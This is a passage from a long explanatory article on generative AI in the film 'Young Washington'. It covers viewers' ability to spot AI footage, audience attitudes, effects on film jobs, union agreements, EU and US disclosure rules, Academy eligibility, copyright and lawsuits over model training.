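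Participants made the opposite mistake with natural scenery, labelling real footage of landscapes as AI slightly more than half the time. Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that people have a general bias towards suspecting AI, but the study's averages don't really support this. Participants mistook real clips for AI 36% of the time and AI clips for real 43% of the time, so if anything they were slightly too trusting.

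Two larger tests from 2026 produced similar results. *DF26* (2026) describes a collection of real and fake videos, with some of the fakes wholly generated and others altered. An estimated 118 student volunteers judged 30 videos at a time. They recognised 76% of the collection's real videos but only 52.6% of its fakes. On two other collections they recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes, and did about equally well on the real videos, so the fakes in the *DF26* collection seem to have been harder to spot.

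*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) used almost 18,000 videos, with three reviewers for each. Reviewers could answer "uncertain", which counted as wrong.

| Study | People judging | AI videos recognised | Real videos recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 57% | 64% |
| *DF26* | About 118 | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Three per video | 60.3% | 71.9% |

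A cinema screen is much larger, which makes faults easier to see, but viewers see each shot only once, for a few seconds, while following the sound and story. An effects artist has also usually corrected the worst faults by hand.

AI was also much rarer in *Young Washington*, where it played a part in only about 100 of perhaps 1,440 shots, than in two of these studies, where half of the videos were fake. Somebody who judged every shot as accurately as the participants in *Synthetic Realities* would correctly identify 57 AI shots, but would also wrongly label 36% of the other 1,340, or about 480, as AI. Only about one in ten of the shots they labelled as AI would be AI shots. Real audiences don't suspect a third of what they see, and a viewer who complained only about glaring cases would be right much more often. Still, the calculation shows how easily people who know that a film contains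 some AI could mistake ordinary shots for AI, as Erwin said viewers had.

Viewers sometimes identify AI correctly. Cheng (2026), in *Hollywood Is in Love With AI*, describes Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old who watched Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* in August. He thought an animated segment looked wrong and decided it was generative AI. Rampe said the animation was "somehow both repetitive and different every time". Roth later admitted using some generative AI in the film. One correct guess doesn't show how often Rampe is wrong, and articles seldom feature people who accuse a film falsely.

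### Does knowing about AI lower people's opinions?

The evidence on labels is mixed, and most of it concerns things other than films. The closest experiment, *The reel deal?* (Crosby and McKenzie, 2025), tested film pitches on 500 people in the United States. AI had produced every pitch, including the choice of director and cast. The researchers told only half of the participants this, then asked everyone how much they expected to enjoy the film and how likely they were to watch it (ScreenHub, *Generative AI use won’t stop films from winning an Oscar*). They found no discernible bias against AI. But a pitch has no pictures, so the result is weak evidence of how people react to a generated battle.

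Research on creative writing is larger and suggests the opposite. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, people rated poems and stories by ChatGPT for quality, creativity and enjoyment. People thought less of the writing when they believed AI had produced it.

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words and told them that a human wrote it, that AI wrote it, or nothing about the author. What people were told had no reliable effect on their ratings of enjoyment, creativity, originality or willingness to recommend the story.

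These results may conflict less than they appear to, because small experiments miss small effects. A rough formula for the smallest difference that an experiment will detect four times out of five is

$$d = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of people in each group and $d$ is measured in standard deviations, a unit for how widely people's ratings usually vary. Todasco and Cesare had about 85 people in each group, so $d$ is 0.43. With 250 in each group, as in the film-pitch experiment, it is 0.25. The 16 writing experiments averaged about 1,700 people each, and with two equal groups that gives about 0.13. A modest penalty for AI could therefore show up in the big studies and stay hidden in the small ones.

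Todasco and Cesare also found that people enjoyed a story more when they thought it had taken more effort, even if it carried the AI label. That might help a film like *Young Washington*, whose actors really did struggle in a pool. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* similarly reports that, although labels reduced engagement with posts, people reacted differently to AI-enhanced content because the human contribution was still clear.

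The research company MediaScience studied AI labels on video ads. TV Technology's *AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports that viewers remembered ads with a text label better than ads without one. The memory score was 36 without a label, 46 with a label in the first three seconds, and 49 with one throughout. But a label may just make people pay attention, and viewers can remember an ad without liking it.

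Whether viewers think AI made an image and how much they like it can also influence each other. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of images, found that people tended to credit the works they liked to humans, whatever the real source. The study can't show whether people liked a picture because they thought a person had made it, or the reverse. Either explanation would fit the reviews of *Young Washington*, in which an admirer of the landscapes credited the cinematographer and critics who disliked the battles blamed AI.

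Researchers could make one version of the river scene with AI and another with conventional effects, then tell half the viewers of each version that it was made with AI and the other half that it wasn't. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of how the scene looks from the effect of what viewers were told.

### What filmgoers say about AI

When researchers ask directly, people are more negative about AI in entertainment than most of the experiments suggest. *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026), published by the entertainment data company Luminate three weeks after *Young Washington* opened, found that Americans were more wary of AI than willing to accept it. Luminate subtracted the share of people who said AI made them less interested in a film from the share who said it made them more interested. The difference was most negative among people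 aged 55 and over, and positive among those aged 13 to 17.

Luminate found that people aged 18 to 24 were less keen than those aged 13 to 17 on films and series with AI-written scripts, by a gap of 58 points. Cheng also reports considerable opposition to AI in cinema among young people who happily use AI themselves.

People's views also depend on how AI is used. In a poll described by Duke University, a majority accepted generative AI for visual effects and dubbing, though the largest group thought films that use AI shouldn't be eligible for major awards. People are more resistant to AI performers. A survey by National Research Group and TheWrap found that 56% thought AI "actors" would never be as good as human ones, while 7% thought they already were. In the MediaScience study, 60% felt a strong need for a label when AI generates people, compared with 46% for animals. *Young Washington*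 kept its human actors and, as far as anyone has said, used AI mostly on their surroundings, which is closer to what people say they accept.

A patriotic historical drama probably attracts a lot of people over 55, the group most hostile to AI in Luminate's survey. If so, many of the viewers who gave the film its A would have told a pollster that AI made them less interested in a film. Some may not have known about the AI, and others may have cared more about the film's subject.

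## What does this way of working mean for people who make films?

On *Young Washington*, generative AI probably displaced more visual effects work than stunt or location work. Nobody has published how many people the production hired, or decided not to hire, because of AI, so the tasks Erwin described are the best available evidence.

At a real frozen river, the production would have needed stunt doubles, safety divers, boat handlers and people to carry equipment along the bank. The pool made most of them unnecessary, with or without AI. The job of widening the river afterwards could go to either AI artists or conventional effects artists.

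| Task | People needed to film it for real | People needed for older effects | People who probably worked on the film's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy river | Stunt doubles, divers, boat and location crew | Modellers, water simulation artists | Pool builders, prop makers, AI artists |
| Two soldiers | Extras or riders, costumers, perhaps horse handlers | Character modellers, animators | Two employees, a small camera crew, AI artists |
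| Cannon fire | Pyrotechnics crew | An effects artist | Prop makers, AI artists |
| Sets and landscapes | Carpenters, painters, location crew | Environment modellers, matte painters | A smaller set crew, AI artists |

The soldier shot is the clearest case of AI standing in for people on set, but extras' wages can't have been much of the saving. The American union minimum for an extra rose by 3% in July 2026 to $231 for eight hours (Hochfeld, 2026, *The 2026 SAG-AFTRA Contract*). It was about $224 during the shoot, so two extras would have cost less than $450 for a day, before benefits. Irish rates may have differed. Uniforms, wigs, muskets and possibly horses would have cost more, and each needs somebody to look after it. If anyone lost a day's work, it was probably a costumer or a horse handler as well as two extras.

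The film also created jobs. Tan describes a screenshot of the credits that lists six people in AI roles, and Gottesman later counted one more artist. If six people worked for 26 weeks, the period assumed in the cost estimate above, they did 156 weeks of work, or about 1.6 weeks for each AI shot (1.8 with the extra artist). Artists using older methods might have needed less time than that for a cannon flash and several times as long for a river. If they had averaged four weeks a shot, AI would have removed more than half of the work. Both methods also need compositors.

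### The case that AI creates work

Erwin argues that high costs threaten film jobs more than AI does. In *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*, he told the Miami Herald that his methods can be three to five times faster, at less than 30% of the cost. He said studios would then approve more projects and "employ more people in aggregate".

Erwin's best example is the series *Moses*. Ben Kingsley had only a short gap before his next job. TheWrap reports that Erwin told a conference his team prepared the series in three weeks and shot it in one. The older way would have taken six months, and Kingsley would no longer have been available. When the Miami Herald asked about the extras AI had replaced, Erwin said the right comparison was with a series that "would have never been made otherwise".

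He also thinks AI can bring back some production work that has left the United States, even as other jobs disappear. The first season of *House of David* was filmed entirely on location in Greece. The second moved some filming to an LED stage in Los Angeles, which brought work to the city but presumably left less for Greek crews.

AI could also open film-making to more directors. When Erwin first pitched *House of David*, executives told him to think of something smaller. For *Moses*, he wrote a script in January, made a four-minute trailer entirely with AI, and had Amazon's approval by the end of the month. A director with no money could make a trailer like that, and Erwin's company plans to train new film-makers. But Erwin already had a hit series by then, which probably impressed Amazon more than the trailer did.

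Whether cheaper productions mean more jobs depends on how many more of them studios make:

$$\text{total work} = n \times w$$

Total work is $nw$, where $n$ is the number of productions and $w$ is the average amount of work on each. If AI cut $w$ to 30% of its old level, studios would have to make 3.3 times as many productions to keep total work the same. If $w$ fell only to 80%, they would need 1.25 times as many. Erwin's figure of 30% is for cost, and labour might fall by more or less than that. If the two fell together, a studio that spent its old budget on 3.3 times as many productions would provide the same amount of work as before. For jobs to grow, studios would have to spend more in total or spend a larger share on wages.

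Erwin's point about *Moses* is harder to apply to *Young Washington*. By the rough estimate above, AI saved at most a fifth of the film's budget, and possibly nothing. The film would probably have gone ahead without AI, perhaps with fewer wide views, so it is fair to ask who would have worked on that version.

### The case that AI removes it

Much of a film's budget goes to wages, so critics argue that if a production costs 70% less, most of the saving has to come from crew, performers and effects companies, and that promises about future films don't replace the income they lose this year.

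*Moses* also supports their case, since AI supplied most of its crowds. The Miami Herald puts the crew at 100, while Erwin has said the series employed 600 people in Los Angeles, according to TheWrap. Both numbers could be right if the 600 includes everyone who worked before and after filming. But neither shows how long the jobs lasted, so the total amount of paid work is unclear.

Effects companies have a particular reason to worry because they sell labour. Semafor says each scene of a conventional effects film takes a massive amount of labour and computing. With generative AI, much of the effort goes into training a model once, before work on any film begins. The model's developer gets paid for that effort, and the effects company may have fewer hours to bill.

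Beginners are likely to lose work first. New effects artists often start with rotoscoping (tracing outlines) or removing wires from a stunt. These tasks usually have a right answer, so a supervisor can check a program's work quickly, and software already does them well. A company that automates them saves money immediately, but it also loses the work it used to train future compositors. Crowd scenes give performers a similar start, since actors often first work on a film set as extras.

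Film-makers who use AI disagree about where to stop. Erwin told the Miami Herald that his "line in the sand" was replacing an actor, and that Kingsley's performance was off limits. *AI Filmmakers Say Humans Need to Be Involved in Productions* (Loving, 2026) reports that the writer and director Eliza McNitt also wants humans to stay on camera. Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, plans to use AI-generated characters instead of well-known actors throughout *Three Guns at Dawn*. He answered worries about employment with "Those jobs are gone, babe," according to The Playlist's *Paul Schrader Reveals ‘Three Guns At Dawn’ Will Be Made Entirely With AI* (2026).

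Erwin's line is narrower than it sounds. Extras are performers as well, and he was willing to generate hundreds of them.

Payroll records could help decide between the two cases. The first two seasons of *House of David* would make a good comparison, because the same company made both and the number of AI shots rose about fivefold. If Wonder Project published the hours that each kind of worker did on each season, anyone could see whether costumers, extras and effects artists lost work and whether others gained it. The comparison wouldn't be exact, because the seasons cover different parts of the story. To test the claim about extra productions, researchers would instead need to know which projects studios had turned down as too expensive, which of those went ahead because of AI, and whether they took money from other projects.

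### What the employment figures can show

Film employment in the United States has fallen sharply, but AI probably didn't cause most of the decline. The Miami Herald reports that Hollywood has lost 30% of its entertainment jobs since a peak in 2022. Longreads (2025), summarising a *Wired* article, reports that US film and television production has fallen 40% since 2022. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI.

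The timing suggests that AI didn't start the decline. Streaming services began cutting back in 2022, and strikes by writers and actors stopped most American production for months in 2023. The Miami Herald describes the first season of *House of David*, released in 2025, as one of the first major commercial productions to include generative AI. AI may have eliminated jobs since then, but it can't explain the losses of the first two years.

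If AI were already letting each production manage with far fewer people, jobs should have fallen faster than production. They seem to have fallen more slowly. With 70% of the jobs and 60% of the production left, there would be about 17% more jobs for the same amount of production than in 2022. This comparison is very crude, because the two figures are nine months apart and may cover different places and kinds of work. It doesn't show that AI creates jobs, but it does mean that quoting the 30% fall in jobs as the number lost to AI would be a mistake.

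National employment figures can also leave out the people AI affects most. According to the Miami Herald, much of Hollywood's rotoscoping went to companies in India and other countries with lower wages. If software takes over that work, the job losses will appear in those countries' employment figures, not California's. Similarly, *Young Washington* is an American story from an American company, but its Irish crew wouldn't count as American jobs whether or not Erwin used AI. A useful study would track hours of work by occupation across several countries and compare productions that use a lot of AI with similar ones that don't.

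### What the unions have negotiated

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, has the most detailed rules on AI. Its *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the agreement that ended the actors' strike, ran from 9 November 2023 to 30 June 2026, so it covered Erwin's filming. The next agreement began on 1 July 2026, two days before the film's release, and lasts four years. Screen Daily reports that 91.4% of votes were in favour of it.

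Both agreements deal at length with digital replicas, computer-made likenesses of a real performer's face, body or voice. Under the 2023 rules, as the union explains them in *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a producer must normally give a performer 48 hours' notice before a scan and get clear consent. The producer also needs consent to use the replica, with a reasonably specific description of the use, and must ask again before using it in another project.

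The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists several gaps that the 2026 agreement closes. Producers can now build a replica from ordinary film footage without scanning anyone, and the agreement makes clear that the same protections apply. A producer who does want a scan must have a business reason that it can explain. Previously, a producer could keep using a replica during a strike if the performer had consented beforehand. The new agreement prohibits this when the use requires consent and the performer could have refused to work.

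The union and the studios bargained hardest over what the contract calls "synthetics", AI-generated people who aren't recognisable as anyone real. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI "actress". Before the talks, people expected the union to ask for a "Tilly Tax", which would require producers to pay into a fund what a human would have earned in the role. Studio sources told TheWrap that the tax was unacceptable because the studios' use of synthetics was still hypothetical (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*).

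Instead, the studios agreed not to give a human role to a synthetic performer unless it brings "significant additional value". They must first notify the union and bargain with it, and must show that the synthetic has an advantage over both a real performer in person and a digital replica of that performer. If they break the rules, the union can ask an arbitrator to award more than the human would have been paid. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this uncertainty will discourage studios. It might equally encourage a studio with good lawyers, and nobody will know which until an arbitrator decides a case.

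Under a new rule, a producer that sells performances to an outside company to train an AI system that the public can buy must tell the union and, if asked, discuss the deal. The rule doesn't seem to apply when Amazon MGM trains models on its own films for use inside Project Nara, because it isn't selling the performances to another company.

Writers, directors and crews have different protections, and few of them apply to the 100 shots. The Writers Guild's 2023 agreement bars companies from treating AI output as a writer's work or requiring a writer to use AI. Its members ratified a new four-year deal in 2026, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios*. The Directors Guild's 2023 agreement requires employers to consult the director before using generative AI for creative elements. That gives directors some influence over studios, but it would have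 changed little on this film, because its director was the main advocate of AI.

The main Hollywood crew union, IATSE, has an agreement until July 2027 that allows employers to require workers to use AI tools. Employers can't make a worker write prompts if doing so would displace another covered worker. This protects costumers and set builders in Los Angeles, but it doesn't automatically apply to an Irish crew. Most visual effects artists have no union contract, so the people whose work AI most directly replaced on *Young Washington* are also among the least protected.

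### How the rules would apply to the two soldiers

The production hasn't said which union agreements, if any, covered *Young Washington* or the two employees whom Erwin filmed in street clothes. Under the SAG-AFTRA rules, the employees' coverage would depend mainly on whether Erwin had hired them as performers and whether the soldiers on screen have their faces.

If the employees were working as background actors and kept their own faces, changing their clothes, such as by giving a man a red coat, would probably need no special consent. The 2023 agreement allows ordinary alterations after filming, including to wardrobe, and lets producers digitally alter a performance if the result stays close to what was scripted or performed.

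Putting him on a galloping horse when he had only walked across a car park is more doubtful. A producer could once have argued that a later script called for a rider. The 2026 agreement rules out that argument because it counts only a script the performer had received by the last day of performing the scene. If the change went beyond that script and the filmed performance, the production would need his consent for a digital replica.

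If the model gave the soldiers new faces, the film would no longer show the employees' likenesses, and the replica rules would protect them much less. According to a union summary, the 2023 agreement also requires consent when a producer puts a performer's name and features into a prompt and the result has a recognisable eye, ear, nose or mouth (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). That rule wouldn't cover a soldier with no recognisable features.

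Each soldier might instead be a synthetic. The definition requires that nobody was hired for the role, that the figure looks like a real human performer, and that no real person supplies the voice. The two soldiers are silent and have invented faces, so they could fit if the employees only gave the model movement to copy. A producer would reply that real people did perform the action, and the definition doesn't make clear how much a person has to perform.

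Under the 2026 rules, a producer who lost that argument would have to explain what a generated soldier added that a human extra couldn't. Crabtree-Ireland expects negotiation and arbitration to take about a month. For one shot, it would be much easier to hire and costume two extras.

Larger crowds are less well protected. Hochfeld notes that the union's contract covers at most 85 background actors on a cinema film. In a battle with 500 extras, most could therefore be working outside the agreement, and replacing those extras with AI would take relatively little work from union members.

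### The Kennedy group's framework

In November 2023, the producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, began holding private meetings of film-makers, actors, studio executives and people from technology companies. The group published its first proposal in August 2026. Rushfield (2026) printed it in *First Look* with an account of the meetings, which he had attended. The group wants the industry to ask where, how and under whose control a film used AI, rather than whether it did, and it proposes three categories for finished footage.

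| Category | What the group puts in it | What might belong there from *Young Washington* |
|---|---|---|
| Utility techniques | Tasks that usually have a correct answer, such as tracing outlines or sharpening filmed pictures | Enlarging filmed shots with an upscaler |
| Human Generative Workflows | Generation inside a larger process that artists control in detail | The river, if artists directed and corrected each stage |
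| Machine Generative | Likenesses, performances, stories or footage that come from prompts alone | An establishing shot generated from a written description |

The group's example of the middle category is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a six-minute animated film that about 45 people made with support from Google DeepMind. Models generated every frame, but artists first painted the film's look by hand and trained small models on those paintings. Animators supplied rough movement for the models to follow. When a result was wrong, the artists painted over it and trained the model again.

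The soldier shot could fit either of the last two categories. Erwin's team gave the model real movement, much as the animators did. But the group also counts images and other inputs as prompts, so filming two people and asking for soldiers might not be enough. The artists would need close control over the coats, the faces and the setting, and Erwin hasn't said how much they had.

More human control doesn't necessarily mean more jobs. Dozens of artists worked on the six minutes of *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, partly because it was an experiment backed by a technology company. A production with less money could hire only five artists and give them just as much control over its pictures.

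The group deliberately left consent and the effects on employment for later discussions. Its document rules out using Human Generative Workflows to replace writers and actors, but has no similar rule for costumers, horse handlers or effects artists. If Erwin's artists had carefully designed every button on the two soldiers' coats, the shot could qualify as human work even if no costumer had worked on it.

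## Must AI shots be disclosed, and who owns them?

The makers of *Young Washington* disclosed its use of AI in the end credits and in Erwin's interview with *Variety*. The credits don't link the AI artists to particular shots, and viewers see them only after buying a ticket and watching the film. The interview has more detail, but most cinemagoers don't read *Variety*. Erwin seems to have told his cast more. In the full interview, which Hiru News reprinted, he said he earned their trust by "communicating in a transparent, honest way" about the tools.

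In July 2026, US federal law appears to have had no general rule that film-makers must label AI images. The two best-known state laws would not have required a label on *Young Washington* either. A New York law that took effect in June 2026 makes advertisers disclose synthetic performers, but it exempts advertisements for films that use such performers in the same way. California's AI Transparency Act, due to take effect on 2 August, covers companies that run large generative AI systems and exempts services that offer only professionally made films and programmes. Other states have their own AI laws, many of them about replicas of real people, so a producer would still have to check each state's rules.

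Distributors can ask for more in private. In guidance published in 2025, for example, Netflix asks its production partners to report planned uses of generative AI and get written approval for some of them. Rules like these protect the distributor but don't inform the audience. Angel's contract with the film-makers isn't public, so it's unclear whether it had a similar clause.

Festivals also differ in their rules on AI. Tribeca showed *Dreams of Violets* in 2026, so it did not ban AI that year, though it may have asked entrants about their use of it. Cannes excludes films from its main competition if AI is their principal authoring tool, according to Digital Trends. With AI in perhaps 7% of its shots, *Young Washington* would almost certainly satisfy that rule.

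Hannan proposes that the Motion Picture Association, which runs the US age ratings, add a second rating for AI, so that people know about its use before they buy a ticket. A film that used AI only for repetitive production tasks would get a lower rating than one with entire generated images or sequences. But if one generated landscape were enough for the higher rating, *Young Washington* would get the same label as *Hell Grind*. A useful rating would have to measure the amount of AI as well as the kind.

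### The European Union's rules

The European Union now requires more disclosure than the credits of *Young Washington* give, but only for some uses of AI. Article 50 of its AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, a month after the film's US release. Companies that supply generative tools must put machine-readable marks in the output, though they have until 2 December to do so for tools already on the market. Film-makers who use the tools must tell viewers about any deep fakes, and the machine-readable marks aren't enough because cinema audiences can't see them.

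The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), adopted on 20 July, explain how to apply Article 50. Under this law, a deep fake is any AI-made or AI-altered image, sound or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly have existed, so an invented redcoat could count but a dragon could not.

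Whether a film must disclose an AI shot depends mostly on what the audience expects. The Commission considers generated backgrounds and special effects unlikely to mislead people who know they are watching a film. It takes a stricter view of generated actors, digital replicas, de-aging and simulated performances. The table shows how this would apply to the kinds of shot Erwin has described if he made them today.

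| Use of AI | Must the film-maker tell viewers? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered actors in a generated river | No | The Commission gives real actors against a generated background as an example |
| Filmed shots enlarged with an upscaler | Probably not | The change is small and technical |
| Generated landscape with no actors | Probably not | It is a background scene in an obvious drama |
| Employees turned into mounted soldiers | Unclear | The coats are an effect, but the riding may be a simulated performance |
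| Actor made to look younger, as in *Moses* | Yes | The Commission lists de-aging |
| Soldier with no performer behind him | Probably | He is a generated actor, though a distant figure may count as background |

The river example holds only if AI hasn't manipulated the actors. If a model redrew the whole frame, including the actors' faces, the film-makers might have to disclose the shot, even if it looked identical to one that needs no label.

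The soldiers are harder to classify. Erwin told *Variety* that he had missed filming the scene during the main shoot, and that AI put the two employees, both Wonder Project executives, on horseback. A costume change is close to an ordinary effect, but these men also appear to ride horses they never rode. A regulator might still not require disclosure if they were on screen for two seconds in the distance.

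The duty to disclose deep fakes is lighter for evidently artistic or fictional works. The film-maker only has to disclose that the material exists, in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Before the guidelines came out, the law firm Wiggin questioned whether this was necessary, because cinemagoers already know that a film is fiction. The Commission in effect accepted that argument for scenery and rejected it for performers. The distinction is sensible, because viewers know that Franklyn-Miller isn't Washington but can't tell from that whether he really fell in the water.

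End credits may not be enough. Article 50 requires disclosure no later than the viewer's first exposure to the material, so opening titles or a notice on the ticket would be safer. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a production company with a turnover of €20 million would face a fine of at most €600,000.

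None of these rules apply to *Young Washington*, because the Commission doesn't require labels on deep fakes generated before 2 August 2026 and the film premiered in June. The exemption would also cover the Spanish release listed for November.

### The Academy's rules

In April 2025 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences announced that AI tools would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination, and that voters should consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship, IBC reported. The Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), issued on 1 May, make acting roles eligible only if humans demonstrably performed them with their consent, and require screenplays to have human authors. The Academy can also ask filmmakers for more information about their use of generative AI.

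These rules apply to films with a qualifying release in 2026, including *Young Washington*. Binns and Thomas (2026) point out in *Most mainstream films already use AI* that the rules don't ban AI from film-making. A film with 100 AI-augmented shots can compete, and so can its actors, because people played the roles.

The visual effects award could lead to more disclosure than any of the AI rules. Members who want to vote in the final round must watch three-minute "before and after" reels from the shortlisted films. If *Young Washington* were shortlisted, its makers would have to show the Academy some of what the camera recorded.

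### What US copyright protects

US copyright protects only what a human author created, so one frame of a film can contain both protected and unprotected material. The US Copyright Office explained in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* (January 2025) that a film doesn't lose protection because its makers used AI as a tool. For example, copyright protects a film with AI-generated effects or background art as a whole, although the generated parts may have no protection by themselves.

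The report describes three ways a person can have rights in a picture that AI helped make: their own work, such as a drawing or photograph fed into the model, is still visible in the result; they changed the generated picture creatively; or they selected and arranged generated material in an original way. In the Office's view, a written prompt isn't enough with current tools because it gives the person too little control over how the picture looks. Running the same prompt 60 times doesn't help either; the Office compares it to rolling the dice again.

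Since March 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office has required anyone registering a work to identify AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from the claim. A generated flash on a cannon might be trivial, but the owners of *Young Washington* would need to disclose a generated valley that fills the screen. The owner of an American film generally has to register it before suing anyone for copying it, and knowingly leaving AI material out of the application could make the registration useless in court. The Office's catalogue is public, but an entry may contain only a phrase such as "some AI-generated images", so it would not replace a list of shots.

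Courts have so far decided the easier question of whether an AI system can be the sole author of a work under copyright law. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his AI system as the only author of a picture. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, holding that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in March 2026. The ruling doesn't settle how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI to count as its author.

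Jason Allen's lawsuit against the Copyright Office, filed in Colorado in September 2024, is more relevant to film-makers. Allen says he used at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning picture with Midjourney, and the Office refused to register it because he wouldn't exclude the generated part from his claim. His best argument is that a photographer also relies on a machine, and may take hundreds of pictures to keep one, but is still considered the author. The Office would answer that a photographer chooses the subject, the angle and the light, and knows roughly what the camera will record, while someone who asks a model for an icy river doesn't choose where the pieces of ice go.

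That answer is persuasive for a short prompt but less so as artists get more control. An artist who sketches the riverbank, sets the camera move and masks each block of ice has decided much of how the shot looks, even if the model generates every pixel.

### Three shots

The first case is a landscape generated entirely from a written description. *Variety* reports that the film has some AI-generated establishing shots, and some of them may be like this. The picture probably has no US copyright, so another film-maker could copy the shot and use it without the sound in a different film. The owners of *Young Washington* would still own the music over the shot and its arrangement in the edited sequence.

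More work by the artist could change that. If somebody designed a fort and painted it into the valley, the fort would be protected. An artist who built a landscape from many separately generated pieces might also be able to protect the arrangement. In January 2025 the Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture its maker assembled by repeatedly regenerating chosen areas. The registration covers the selection and arrangement, not the pieces. Nobody knows how many changes a film-maker would need to make to a generated landscape to protect it, or whether adjusting its colours would count.

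Copyright may also depend on the country. Irish law treats the person who makes the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, so an AI-generated landscape with no US copyright might have some protection in Ireland, where the crew filmed. But European courts usually look for an author's own creative choices, and it isn't clear how the Irish rule fits with that.

In the second case, filmed actors appear in a generated river, and the film's owners have a much stronger claim. People chose the camera position, lit the pool and directed the performances, so copyright protects the footage. If compositors laid that footage over the river, their mask roughly marks the part of the shot where the claim is strongest. Copying the men and the raft would infringe, but copying only a stretch of the far bank might not.

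The claim is a little weaker if a model redrew the actors. For *Rose Enigma*, the artist Kris Kashtanova ran a hand drawing through an AI image generator, and the Copyright Office registered the parts of the drawing that were still visible in the result. By the same reasoning, the framing and performances would probably stay protected as long as a viewer could recognise them from the original footage. The splashes where real water meets generated water are harder to divide, but a dispute is unlikely to depend on them.

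The third case, the two executives re-dressed as soldiers, is the least certain. Copyright protected their footage when it was filmed, since even a simple shot involves choices about angle and framing. The protection left in the AI version depends on how much of that footage survived. If the faces, background and composition are still there, the shot is like the redrawn river. If the model kept only the men's movements and generated the rest, very little human expression may be left, because copyright doesn't protect an ordinary way of walking or sitting. The uniforms add little in either case, because they have no human author if a model generated them, and an accurate copy of a 1755 army coat wouldn't be very original even if a costumer had sewn it.

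The production companies presumably own any rights in these shots, because film contracts normally transfer the rights in the crew's work to the producer. An AI company's terms may also give customers all the rights in what they generate, but no contract can create a copyright where the law doesn't provide one.

None of this lets anyone copy *Young Washington*. The script, the performances, the music, the editing and more than 1,300 ordinary shots have full copyright protection. The gap in protection matters more for material a studio wants to use again. If an AI model generated the design of a fort, a rival could put the same fort in its own film about 1776.

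### Were the models lawfully trained?

A film-maker can own a shot even if the model used to make it was trained illegally. Developers copy huge numbers of images and videos to train their models, often without permission. In the United States, they usually defend this as fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, how much of it the developer took, and whether the copying harms the market for the original.

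The film studios' main test of this is their litigation against Midjourney. Disney and Universal sued the company in June 2025 over both its training and its output. *Disney and Universal sue AI startup Midjourney in first-of-its-kind clash* (2025) reported that the studios called Midjourney an "AI-powered vending machine" and said it let users produce pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek without permission. Warner Bros. Discovery sued in September. Mogin Law's *Ruh-Roh! Major Studios Charge AI Generator Midjourney With Copyright Violations* describes its claims as direct infringement and secondary infringement, which here means responsibility for copying by Midjourney's users. The cases were soon joined in a federal court in California, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*.

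Midjourney replied that its model learns patterns and techniques as an artist does and doesn't reproduce its training material. It also said that it can't police tens of millions of users and that the studios suing it use it too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. A year later, on the day *Young Washington* opened (3 July 2026), a Hiru News headline reported that Midjourney was demanding that the studios reveal their own use of AI.

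Warner wants either Midjourney's profits from the infringement or up to $150,000 for each work infringed. TechRound reports that the damages could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. At the maximum rate, about 670 works would bring the damages to $100 million.

The claims about output are probably easier to prove, because a jury can see that a picture shows Darth Vader. They also matter less to a film like *Young Washington*. If the studios won only on output, Midjourney might have to block requests for famous characters, which filmmakers don't need to generate a colonial river. A ruling that the training itself was illegal would be much more serious, since other developers may have trained their models in similar ways.

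In June 2025, two federal judges in California took different views of training in lawsuits that authors had brought over language models. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market, and suggested that plaintiffs with better evidence would often win. The film studios may have such evidence. A model that can generate a finished battlefield shot competes with people who sell effects and stock footage more directly than a chatbot competes with a particular novel.

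### What a production risks

The studios' suits don't concern *Young Washington* or its makers, and Midjourney isn't one of the three platforms Erwin named. Nobody has named the models behind the shots, so outsiders can't check what the developers trained them on. The risk would be lower if the artists used Project Nara's in-house models, provided Amazon holds the necessary rights to the films and series it trained them on.

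A production is responsible for what it puts on the screen, but not automatically for copying that a developer did during training. If a generated shot copies a recognisable part of somebody else's film, the owner can sue the production, and it is no defence that the artist had never seen the original. The developer's training records could help the owner by showing that the model had access to the film. The risk is small for muddy rivers and forests, because no one owns their general look. It is greater for a distinctive building, creature or costume, or when an artist names another film in the prompt.

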